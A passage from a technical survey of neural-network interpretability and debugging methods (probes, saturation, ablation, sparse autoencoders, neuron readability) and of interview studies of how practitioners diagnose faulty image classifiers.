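Nguyen and colleagues describe the history of the field as a series of such computational shortcuts: influence functions in 2017, faster but less precise versions in 2020 and 2021, and, after the 2023 boom in language models, adaptations for models with billions of weights. Later work still describes a trade-off between computation and precision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents TracIn as a way to avoid inverting the Hessian, but cautions that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. When a model has billions of weights, a developer also cannot easily verify a document's score by removing the document and retraining. They can instead remove or relabel a group of high-scoring examples in the fine-tuning data, repeat that shorter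 stage of training, and see whether the behaviour changes.

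## How analyses of layers, neurons and weights work

Integrated gradients cannot identify a layer that does nothing, so a developer who suspects there is one has to measure what happens between the input and the output. This requires access to the network's activations, and sometimes to its weights and gradients.

### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how much of the task a network has solved by a given layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. The developer needs a trained network and a set of labeled examples. With the network's weights frozen, the developer runs the examples through it and records the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$. A separate classifier then learns to predict the labels from those activations alone:

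$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into a probability for each class. The result is an error rate for each layer, preferably measured on examples the probe did not train on. For design, the question is at which layer the error stops falling.

The error falls because later layers arrange the information about the photograph better, although they cannot contain more of it than earlier layers. Similarly, a printed list of a photograph's pixel values contains everything the picture does, but a person reading the list could not find a lion in it.

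Alain and Bengio put a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The error was 94 per cent after the first block, 76 per cent after the seventh and 31 per cent after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, so every long stretch of the network appears to contribute.

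They also deliberately built a network that was much too deep for recognizing handwritten digits, with 128 layers, and added a connection that let the signal bypass the first 64. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed layers remained unused. The loss would not have revealed this, and neither would a glance at the weights, which were not zero in those layers.

Developers use shortcuts to save memory and time when they probe large networks. The early layers of an image network can output millions of numbers per picture, and a probe on all of them would take up more space than the network itself. Developers therefore average the activations over positions in the picture or keep a random subset of them. Saving the activations to disk also makes probing faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 pictures per second through ResNet-50 but could read saved activations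 for 6,000 per second. At those speeds, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures takes about three and a half hours when running the network and under four minutes when reading from disk.

A low error doesn't prove that the layer learned anything in training. In a small digit classifier, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a developer should run the same probes on an untrained copy and compare the results. A flat stretch doesn't prove that a layer is useless either, because a linear probe can only separate classes with straight boundaries. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) gives the example of two classes arranged as one ring inside another, which a linear probe cannot separate even though they don't overlap.

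Ben-Shaul and Dekel's alternative fits a set of decision trees to each layer's activations and scores how simple the boundaries between classes are, whatever their shape. They tested it on three versions of VGG, a plain image network that comes in several depths. The score improved little from the 16-layer version to the 19-layer one, and the two had similar test accuracy. They also planted a fault in a seven-layer network by making the fourth layer's filters move five positions at a time although each covered only three, so the layer skipped part of its input. The score dropped sharply at the fourth layer. It also declined over the first three layers because the fourth was blocking the gradients they needed to learn, so a developer who started where the score first declined would have examined a layer with no fault of its own.

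### Layer saturation

Saturation summarises a layer's activity in one number, without labels or a second classifier. It is the number of eigendirections needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, divided by the output's dimension.

An eigendirection is easiest to picture with two neurons. If their activations always rise and fall together, a plot of one against the other is a straight line, and a single direction describes all the variation even though the layer has two dimensions. For a larger layer, the developer runs many inputs through the network, records the layer's activations and computes their covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the eigendirections. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles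 to the first, and so on. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the variance along it. For a layer of dimension $d$, with the eigenvalues in descending order, saturation is

$$s = \frac{1}{d}\,\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i \ge 0.99\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i\Big\}$$

Suppose a layer has eight dimensions with these shares of the variance:

| Eigendirection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
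| Share of variance (%) | 60 | 30 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Running total (%) | 60 | 90 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.95 | 99.98 | 100 |

Two directions explain 90 per cent, which is below the threshold, and three explain 99.5 per cent. The layer therefore needs three of its eight directions, which gives a saturation of 37.5 per cent. This result depends on the threshold. At 99.9 per cent, the layer would need five directions and its saturation would be 62.5 per cent.

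In a convolutional layer, the dimension is the number of filters. *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021) explains that each position in the picture counts as a separate sample, so a 14 by 14 grid yields 196 samples per photograph.

*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020), which introduced saturation, describes it as a level indicator for the useful part of a layer's output. The paper also estimated that at most about 2,071 directions are relevant in VGG19, whose layers have 5,860 dimensions in total. Saturation is therefore relevant to a network's width as well as its depth, since a layer that fills a small part of its space may have more filters than it needs.

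Saturation is hard to interpret alone, however. If the developer in the example doubled the width to 16 and the activations still varied in three directions, saturation would fall to 18.75 per cent even though the layer did the same work. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (2021) warns that the absolute value does not indicate how active a layer is, and that researchers had until then compared saturation only between layers of one network. Variance also doesn't measure importance, since a direction with 0.3 per cent of the variance might be the one that separates kitchens from dining rooms.

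### Tail patterns

When a developer plots saturation layer by layer, some networks show a run of low values, usually at the end. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* calls this run a tail pattern if its layers have less than half the average saturation of the other layers. If the other layers average 40 per cent, for example, the layers in a tail are below 20 per cent.

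When Richter and colleagues trained VGG16 on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the last six of its 13 convolutional layers formed a tail, where probes did about as well as the whole network. Richter and colleagues call such layers unproductive because they hardly improve the classification.

The receptive field explains why the tail starts where it does. Each filter in VGG16 is three positions wide, so each layer widens the field by two positions. The network halves its grid between groups of layers, so one position corresponds to two pixels after the first halving, four after the second and eight after the third. The field is 5 pixels wide after the second layer, 14 after the fourth, 32 after the sixth and 40 after the seventh. The eighth layer is therefore the first whose input has a receptive field larger than the image.

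Saturation counts the directions in which a layer's activations vary. It falls in the tail because every position comes to hold the same information, so activations differ less between positions and vary in fewer directions. Richter and colleagues trained a separate probe at each position of several layers. In early layers, probes at the central positions predicted best and those at the corners worst, because patches at the corners extend past the edge of the image. In the last layer, each position alone did as well as all positions averaged together.

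A tail can form because the objects in the pictures are small, even if the layers aren't bad in themselves. ResNet18, trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures at three sizes, reached 84.6 per cent accuracy at 32 pixels, 92.8 at 224 and 86.8 at 1,024. At the smallest size, the last third of the network was unproductive. At the largest, the first half contributed little, presumably because its patches were too small to contain anything recognizable. Enlarging a picture adds no detail, so the difference in accuracy came from how well the picture's size suited the network. To test whether the size of the picture or the object mattered, Richter and colleagues pasted the 32-pixel images onto a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The tail looked much as it had at 32 pixels, so the object's size mattered, not the picture's.

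Developers can either reduce the network's receptive field, as ResNet's own CIFAR-10 version does, or keep the architecture and enlarge the images, which takes more computation. Connections that bypass layers also help, because they carry information from small patches to later layers. Without them, ResNet18's accuracy at 32 pixels fell from 84.6 to 79.1 per cent.

Probes and saturation agree in these experiments. But both methods only measure the network, so neither shows what would happen if someone removed the tail and retrained the network.

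### Distributions of weights, activations and gradients

The simplest inspection is to plot a layer's numbers as histograms. Plotting weights requires only the saved model, plotting activations also requires a batch of inputs, and plotting gradients requires inputs, labels and a loss. Developers usually plot all three for each layer during training to see whether signal passes forward through the network as activations and backward as gradients. The plots help them choose the activation function (the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs), the starting weights and the learning rate, and decide whether a deep network needs connections that bypass layers.

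Two patterns have well-known explanations. If a neuron uses ReLU and outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so training can no longer change its weights. This is called a dead neuron. If the gradients shrink steadily toward the input, the early layers learn slowly or not at all. The sigmoid, an older activation function, can cause this because its slope is at most 0.25 and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by that slope at every layer. With weights of about 1, ten layers multiply the gradient by at most $0.25^{10}$, which is less than a millionth. In Ben-Shaul and Dekel's comparison of activation functions, a network with sigmoids separated the classes far less well than one with ReLU. A step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, did worst.

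A normal-looking histogram is weak evidence that a network is working properly. The unused half of Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network had nonzero weights, and a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the size of the activations it multiplies. An abnormal histogram may have several causes. For example, many dead neurons could result from a high learning rate, poor starting weights or badly scaled inputs, and only some of these are matters of design.

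In language models, researchers look more at how much each layer changes its input than at single weights. These models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. If the stream is a vector of length 100 and a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it, the stream before and after has a cosine similarity of 0.999. Adjacent layers often look nearly identical because such updates barely turn the vector, though the updates might still be important. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites earlier work that found similarities above 0.99 between adjacent layers. These similarities dropped substantially when the researchers left out the part that each layer passes on unchanged.

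The same paper cites measurements of the updates in two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, where layers in the second half contribute far less than those in the first. It also describes a check based on a layer's Jacobian, a table of how each output changes with each input. In some transformers, the Jacobian of the deep layers approaches the identity matrix, so a change to the input comes out almost unaltered. After comparing such measurements with a null baseline, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* attributes the redundancy to the architecture rather than to a training failure. If so, retraining the same design more carefully will not make the later layers contribute more.

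### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a neuron responds to. It starts with an image of random noise and computes how the activation $a_n$ of the chosen neuron changes with each pixel. This is the same kind of gradient as in gradient saliency, with a neuron in place of the class score. The method then changes the image a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

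$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_n}{\partial I}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step. The method needs the network but no data. It produces an image that activates the neuron strongly, and a person then has to decide what the image shows.

An image generated to activate a neuron can be difficult to interpret. Ju, Park and Lee (2023) note in *NeuroInspect* that one neuron may respond to several things, which the image tends to mix into something abstract. The usual alternative is to find the photographs in a dataset that activate the neuron most. These are easy to interpret, but they are limited to what the dataset contains and what ranks at the top. For one neuron in a ResNet18, the top photographs gave no indication that it also responded to spiders.

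Ju and colleagues address this problem by visualizing a neuron for one class at a time. Their method looks for an image that raises both the neuron's activation and the network's score for a chosen class. It also favors images that match the class name according to CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. CLIP is part of the reason the images are clearer, but it may also add details that the examined network doesn't use.

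A network has too many neurons to visualise them all, so *NeuroInspect* first narrows the search. For each misclassified photograph, it takes the activations just before the final decision and finds a small change to them that would produce the correct label. A penalty on the size of the change keeps most activations as they are. It treats the neurons that need changing most often across all the mistakes as possible causes of the errors. In the room classifier, one of them might respond to seats. Some neurons are too active in the misclassified photographs, which could point to a misleading feature, and others are not active enough, which could point to a missing one.

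Feature visualisation shows what a network has learned, so it helps little with decisions about depth or width. In an example from Ju and colleagues, the picture for "fireboat" contains water jets. A developer who sees this will want photographs of fireboats without jets.

### Removing neurons and layers

Ablation tests a part of a trained network by disabling it. The developer replaces the output of a neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer with zero or with its average value, then runs a set of test examples and measures the drop in accuracy or rise in loss. Unlike a probe, ablation shows whether the network relies on that part. For example, when Bau and colleagues disabled four neurons, their network became much worse at recognizing ski resorts.

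Analyses of layers look for ones the design could do without. Skipping a layer is simple in a network with a residual stream, because the stream passes by the layer unchanged. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) skipped layers to see how this changed the contributions of later layers and the final output. Using this and other measures, the study found that language models underuse their depth across model sizes, training strategies and kinds of task. It doesn't propose a way to make models use their depth better.

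Which layers seem redundant depends on the test. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next word well. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared layers chosen for removal by perplexity with layers chosen by how clearly the model favours the right answers on a task. The layers chosen by perplexity formed a block in the middle and later part of the network, while those chosen by the task measure were more scattered. A layer that looks redundant by perplexity may still be critical for reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that the shallow layers matter most for predicting words and retrieving facts, and the middle and deep layers for reasoning and generating text. A developer who cut the deep layers after looking only at perplexity could damage the abilities users care about most.

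Testing layers one at a time can mislead as well. If two layers do the same work, disabling either changes little, but disabling both may ruin the model. Testing every combination is impractical because there are more than ten million ways to remove 8 layers from a network of 32. Ablation also removes a layer after later layers have learned to use its output, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a shorter network trained from the start would do worse. A developer deciding whether to use fewer layers still has to train the shorter network.

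### Sparse autoencoders

The large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder addresses a problem called superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three concepts: stools, ovens and curtains. It could give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$\text{stools} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{ovens} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \text{curtains} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

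Neither neuron now corresponds to one concept. The first has the same activation, $-0.5$, for ovens and curtains, and the second has activations with opposite signs for the two.

The autoencoder takes the layer's activation vector $x$ and computes a longer vector $f$, with one number for each dictionary entry. From $f$ it then tries to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

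Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

If the three directions serve as both $W_e$ and $W_d$ and there are no constants, a photograph of an oven gives products of $-0.5$ with the stool direction, 1 with the oven direction and $-0.5$ with the curtain direction. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the oven entry, and the reconstruction is exact. A photograph with both a stool and an oven gives 0.5 for each, so the reconstruction contains the right concepts at only half their strength. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

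The autoencoder is trained without labels for the concepts. Researchers interpret an entry afterwards by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, and then often test the interpretation by raising or lowering the entry and watching the output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method works on a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on the residual stream in the middle of the model and found entries that people could interpret.

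The developer has to choose the layer, the size of the dictionary and the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty, and needs activations from very many inputs. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several, and a stronger penalty gives cleaner entries but a worse reconstruction, so the list of concepts depends partly on the settings. Good scores for reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee that the entries reflect anything the network learned. As with probes, a copy of the network with random weights is a useful control, and the developer can train a second autoencoder on it for comparison.

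A sparse autoencoder is the least useful of these methods for designing a network. It might suggest that a narrow layer represents more features than it has neurons, but the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of entries doesn't indicate how wide the layer should be.

### Findings about design and findings about learned content

"This layer adds nothing" is a finding about design, and "this unit responds to faces" is a finding about learned content. For the room classifier, the methods might produce findings like these:

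| Method | About the design | About what the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Error stops falling after the eighth layer | The fifth layer's activations show whether stools are present |
| Saturation | The last layers form a tail | None, since it counts directions without identifying them |
| Distributions | Gradients vanish before they reach the first layer | One neuron is dead |
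| Feature visualisation | Usually none | A neuron responds to seats |
| Ablation | Skipping the last block changes no labels | Silencing a neuron corrects the misread kitchen |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually none | One entry is active for seats around a table |

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine retraining the same architecture from different random starting weights. Alain and Bengio point out that neurons in two separately trained copies may have entirely different roles, so the neuron for seats in one copy could be somewhere else in the other or have no counterpart. The tail in VGG16 should reappear in the same place, because receptive field widths depend only on the design, not the weights.

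A finding about a model's design still depends on the data. The eighth layer of VGG16 is unproductive for objects 32 pixels wide but might be essential for larger ones. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* concludes that redundancy in a language model varies with the examples and the measure that researchers use to look for it. A developer should therefore check a layer on the inputs and tasks the product will handle before deleting it.

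Some findings also leave developers with more guesswork than others. A neuron that responds to seats suggests which photographs to collect. Probe accuracy that stays flat from layer to layer suggests that the network is too deep for its input, but the developer still has to choose between removing layers, shrinking the filters, adding bypass connections and enlarging the pictures. Testing each change requires another training run.

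### Whether single neurons are readable

For several years, most researchers doubted that each neuron stands for one thing, though findings about learned content would be simplest if it did. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an early version of the image network Inception that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation, and sparse autoencoders were the main response to it.

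In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, including a circuit he helped find in 2019. He examined the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

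His explanation is that a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the end result might think these inputs were unrelated. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in the last layers of Inception to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret before ordinary improvements to the design, but 99 to 100 per cent were afterwards, with the same model size and training data. So a developer's choice of architecture may affect how much these methods can reveal later.

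The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people will disagree about whether to count that as one thing or three.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron does to the output. In a transformer, these neurons are in the part of each layer called the MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and that vector makes certain words more likely. One neuron in an open Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated,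 but both times the neuron contributes the name "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron that never does this could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also switched neurons off to see how the model stores facts. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A person can therefore read parts of a stored fact from individual neurons, but usually won't find the whole fact in one.

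In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied a Qwen model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. Its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

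The sparsity result came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, the computation could still be far too large for a person to follow. This doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate, which concerns the meaning of neurons and which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

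Some of the disagreement may be about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If so, the neurons could be readable while the stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders, still needed a dictionary to be readable. The recent evidence makes it hard to argue that MLP neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, at least in the open models examined. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can check their unreleased architectures, as testingthewaters (2026) observes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

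Neurons appeal to developers because they come with the model and need no further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a developer who already has labels is probably better off with a probe.

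## Interviews on failing models: the questions developers ask

The practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed about the room classifier wanted to know whether a network was the right size for its task. They said they would check by watching how training went or trying a different network. None of the 18 mentioned linear probes, which can show that a network has more layers than it needs.

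### The task and its planted faults

Each interview lasted about an hour. The participants came from 17 organisations, and their work ranged from automated X-ray diagnosis to checking airport luggage. Seven had at least four years' experience building image models, seven had less, and four had built only a few of them.

The interviewers asked each participant to take over the intern's model and decide whether the company could deploy it or had to improve it first. They gave participants the model's accuracy, sample photographs with its labels, and a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model gives each label to each type of room. The model was hypothetical, so participants described what they would do without training or testing anything.

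The researchers built several faults into the case, including the stools in the misread kitchen. The living rooms that the model labeled as bedrooms all contained sofas that looked like beds. The training photographs were glossy pictures from the Web, whereas blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. All of these faults are in the data or in what the model learned from it. None is a structural bug, so the interviews cannot show how well practitioners would recognize a network with too many or too few layers.

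Participants had no common standard for deployment. One wanted accuracy above 95 per cent because the users' safety depended on it. Others would have compared the model with existing ones or with how often people agree about such rooms, or left the decision to the client. Most concentrated on wrong labels, and only two worried about natural changes in the pictures, such as darker photographs on a cloudy day. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or long experience discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewers raised the subject. A developer who is satisfied with a model's accuracy may therefore never use an explanation method on it. One participant said they stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9 per cent accuracy.

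### Experts start with structure, novices with data

The literature that Balayn and colleagues started from divides bugs into structural ones and training ones. Their participants made finer distinctions, so the researchers split the training bugs into four kinds. In the room classifier, the five resulting kinds might look like this:

| Kind of bug | Possible example | When experts looked for it |
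|---|---|---|
| Structural | Too many layers for so few photographs | First |
| Data statistics | Far fewer kitchens than bedrooms | First |
| Data engineering | Shrinking the pictures makes ovens unrecognizable | Next |
| Training parameters | A learning rate that is too high | Next |
| Data content | Stools appear only in dining rooms | Last |

The experts worked by elimination for practical reasons. They could check the structure and the class sizes without studying any photographs, and one called looking at the images "the last step". Another checked the structure first mainly to rule it out. This expert thought that an unsuitable architecture would limit a model's performance whatever the data, so if a model performed reasonably well, its remaining errors probably had another cause. In the room classifier, this order would have led the experts to most of the planted faults last.

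Participants with less experience began with the data because they knew more about it than about the model. One hoped better data would help the model learn more. If it didn't, this participant thought the model should change, but did not know how to improve it. Some assumed better data could fix any failure. Balayn and colleagues call this a mistake, because a network that suited a small dataset may underfit a larger one.

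Cost was another reason, besides experience, to prefer changing the data. One expert pointed out that changing a model takes a machine learning specialist's time, while crowd workers can supply labeled pictures much more cheaply. The expert made an exception for medical imaging, where every scan comes from a patient and a team often can't collect more. A finding about data can therefore be easier to act on because of who can do the work, regardless of how good the explanation is.

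### Answering design questions by trial

The researchers' list of questions that practitioners ask about failing models includes "Is the model too large/small for the task?" Developers usually approach this question by considering overfitting and underfitting. A model overfits when it learns details of its training photographs that don't carry over to new ones, which is more likely when it has many weights and few examples. It underfits when it does badly even on the training photographs, sometimes because it is too small.

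Experts looked for both problems in learning curves, which plot the loss during training for both the training data and a set of photographs held back for checking. If the training loss keeps falling while the other loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting. If this happened to the room classifier after the tenth epoch, the developer would know that something was wrong, but not whether to remove layers, collect more photographs or stop training earlier. One expert would respond with regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) or add altered copies of the training photographs. Neither requires changing the number or size of the layers.

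The experts' other approach was to try several architectures and training settings and keep the best combination. One described doing this "dumbly" at the start of a project, without being sure that the architecture was at fault. In traditional debugging, a programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it before applying a fix. These experts went straight to possible fixes, with only the unstated hypothesis that they had not yet explored the alternatives. If a smaller network did better, they would have a better model but wouldn't know whether the old one had been too deep, too wide or badly matched to its learning rate.

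Trial and error can be a reasonable strategy. Swapping one standard network for another takes little work when a software library provides both, and each swap might fix the model, which probing it cannot do. But trial and error takes a long time when training is slow, because the number of runs grows quickly. Testing every combination of three architectures, three learning rates and two image sizes takes 18 training runs.

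The interviews provide less evidence about structural bugs than about data. Only experts discussed structure and training settings in any detail, and the interviewers chose not to go deeply into either. The researchers also based some of the questions in their bank on what participants did, so participants may never have asked those questions aloud. The bank doesn't show how many people each question came from. The interviews show that experienced developers consider a model's size, but not how often, or whether they would use a method that gave them a better answer about size.

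### Four uses of saliency maps

Saliency maps were almost the only explanation method participants mentioned. One participant also used t-SNE, which plots similar images close together. The interviewers asked about explanations directly and showed examples, so a lack of prompting doesn't explain the short list. Balayn and colleagues attribute the short list to practitioners not knowing the research. Knowing it may not be enough, though, because only about half of the more experienced participants could think of a use for an unfamiliar kind of explanation when they saw one.

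Participants most often used the maps to look for faults in the content or processing of the data. They would take the photographs from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as kitchens labeled as dining rooms, and compare the highlighted areas with those in correctly labeled kitchens. If tables stood out and stoves did not, the model might be relying on the wrong objects. Only three participants would have tested such a suspicion before acting on it. The rest generally preferred to make a correction, retrain and see whether the model improved. One of the three would have covered everything in the picture except the suspicious feature and checked whether the model became more confident. One expert doubted that anyone could judge the maps this way, since kitchens can contain tables too.

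Some experts checked for overfitting with saliency maps, looking at the overall shape of the highlighted areas more than at the objects in them. One took very small areas as a sign of too much training. An overfitting network may be too large, so this data-level method can help with a design question. But the study did not test whether small areas indicate overfitting. The shape also depends on the method, because gradient saliency tends to produce scattered dots and Grad-CAM broad patches for the same network. Learning curves are a more direct check, since they show performance on photographs the model has not trained on.

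The remaining uses of saliency maps came after most of the debugging. Some participants looked through a random selection of maps as a final check that the model relied on sensible features. Most also used maps to show clients or specialists, such as doctors, which features the model used. Developers can do both without fixing anything, so the popularity of saliency maps is weak evidence that they help people find bugs.

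### Which explanations help at which step

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) tested whether practitioners would benefit from a wider choice of explanations. They gave 18 practitioners a real model and an interface with several kinds of explanation. The model sorted photographs of birds into ten species, and the researchers had picked the training pictures so that it would learn misleading features. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. The pine grosbeaks in the training pictures were red males, so the model mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches.

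The interface showed a saliency map for each photograph and a list of features for each species. To make the lists, crowd workers described what the maps highlighted, and a program counted how often each description appeared with each label. An entry might show that a cactus was a feature in 20 per cent of the pictures the model labeled as gila woodpeckers. Participants could also search for a feature or read what an ornithologist would look for.

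The different explanations suited different steps:

| Step | What participants found useful |
|---|---|
| Choosing an error to investigate | The confusion matrix |
| Suspecting a feature the model uses often | The lists, where "water" or "branch" looked out of place |
| Suspecting the cause of a rare error | Individual photographs and their saliency maps |
| Checking a suspicion | More maps, the lists, or a search for the feature |
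| Judging whether a feature is legitimate | Expert knowledge about the species |

Explaining some errors required both lists and maps. For example, the model mistook a goldfinch for a pine grosbeak. The lists showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks, and the saliency map highlighted an area of the goldfinch picture that looked reddish because of the picture's brightness. The lists alone could not have explained the error, because they contained nothing about brightness.

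Participants found an average of 3.5 faults, and at least one experienced participant found seven. The researchers awarded a full point for a fault with a suitable correction and half a point for a fault without one. Three experienced participants found fewer than two faults because the interface didn't match how they normally debugged, and they did not want to examine features. The study had no comparison group working without explanations, and the researchers directed everyone to four of the failures, so it can't show how many faults people would have found unaided.

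The explanations also led people to wrong diagnoses. Some assumed that any feature a map highlighted in a correctly labeled picture was a good one, which the cactus example shows to be false. Others formed a theory from a few pictures and, without checking it, proposed fixes that would not have worked. One decided that the model relied too much on color for most species, found pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults.

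Participants with the most experience of image models mostly kept to saliency maps, which they already knew, while those with less experience moved more freely between maps and lists. Familiarity may explain some of the popularity of saliency maps. All the planted faults were again in the data, and the interface had no tools for inspecting layers or comparing architectures. The researchers had also designed the interface after interviews about a scene classifier much like the one in *Faulty or Ready?*, so the two papers are not independent evidence of what practitioners normally do.

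### Acting on a saliency map

Developers may behave differently with their own models. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five industry developers whose work included detecting fake receipts and sorting images into more than 4,000 classes. The researchers recruited people who already used saliency maps, so the interviews show how saliency map users work but not how common they are.

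All five developers used the maps to find weaknesses that might matter on unfamiliar images. One wanted to see the map for every image, but producing and arranging the maps took so much coding that the developers usually checked misclassified images at most. The developer with more than 4,000 classes could examine only a few major ones. The developers also had trouble telling whether a strange map indicated a real weakness or just noise, and one compared judging a model by a few maps to cherry-picking.

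Repairing a model was harder still. Sun and colleagues write that all five interviewees found it difficult or impossible to change a model as they intended, although their tally lists only two with this complaint. One of the two had added training images to counterbalance a failing class, with unpromising results. After a data-level method produced maps that made no sense, the other suspected that the model needed an "architectural leap" but had no idea what it should be. Many of those failures remained unsolved.

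A third developer used saliency maps to compare architectures. ResNet did better on some tasks and VGG on others, and the maps seemed to explain why. Input attribution can help developers choose a design in this way, but only by comparing complete networks. If ResNet's maps cover the right object and VGG's do not, the developer has a reason to choose ResNet but still doesn't know which part of its design made the difference.

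Sun and colleagues then built DeepFuse, a tool that lets developers correct a model through its saliency maps. The developer marks maps that highlight irrelevant objects, and the tool suggests a better outline, which the developer can redraw. The tool then trains the model further with two losses, one for wrong predictions and one for highlighting the wrong area. Twelve experienced developers spent two days using it to revise a model that classified people in photographs by gender. All of their revised models had higher accuracy and more sensible maps than existing techniques produced.

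DeepFuse makes a finding about the input easier to act on, because the developer can correct the highlighted area without working out which images to collect. It changes the model's weights but not its architecture, so it would not have helped the developer who suspected that the model needed a new design. In the first interviews, one developer said they would probably not use a new tool that took more effort than their current way of diagnosing models, and another still regarded accuracy as "the king".

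### Two question banks

Balayn and colleagues took the idea of a question bank from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), whose bank represents the needs of product users instead of developers. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people at IBM, mostly designers and user researchers, about what the users of their products wanted to know. They prepared questions in nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the performance. The other six cover how the model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make a different one, what it would predict if the input changed, what changes would alter the prediction, and what changes would preserve it.

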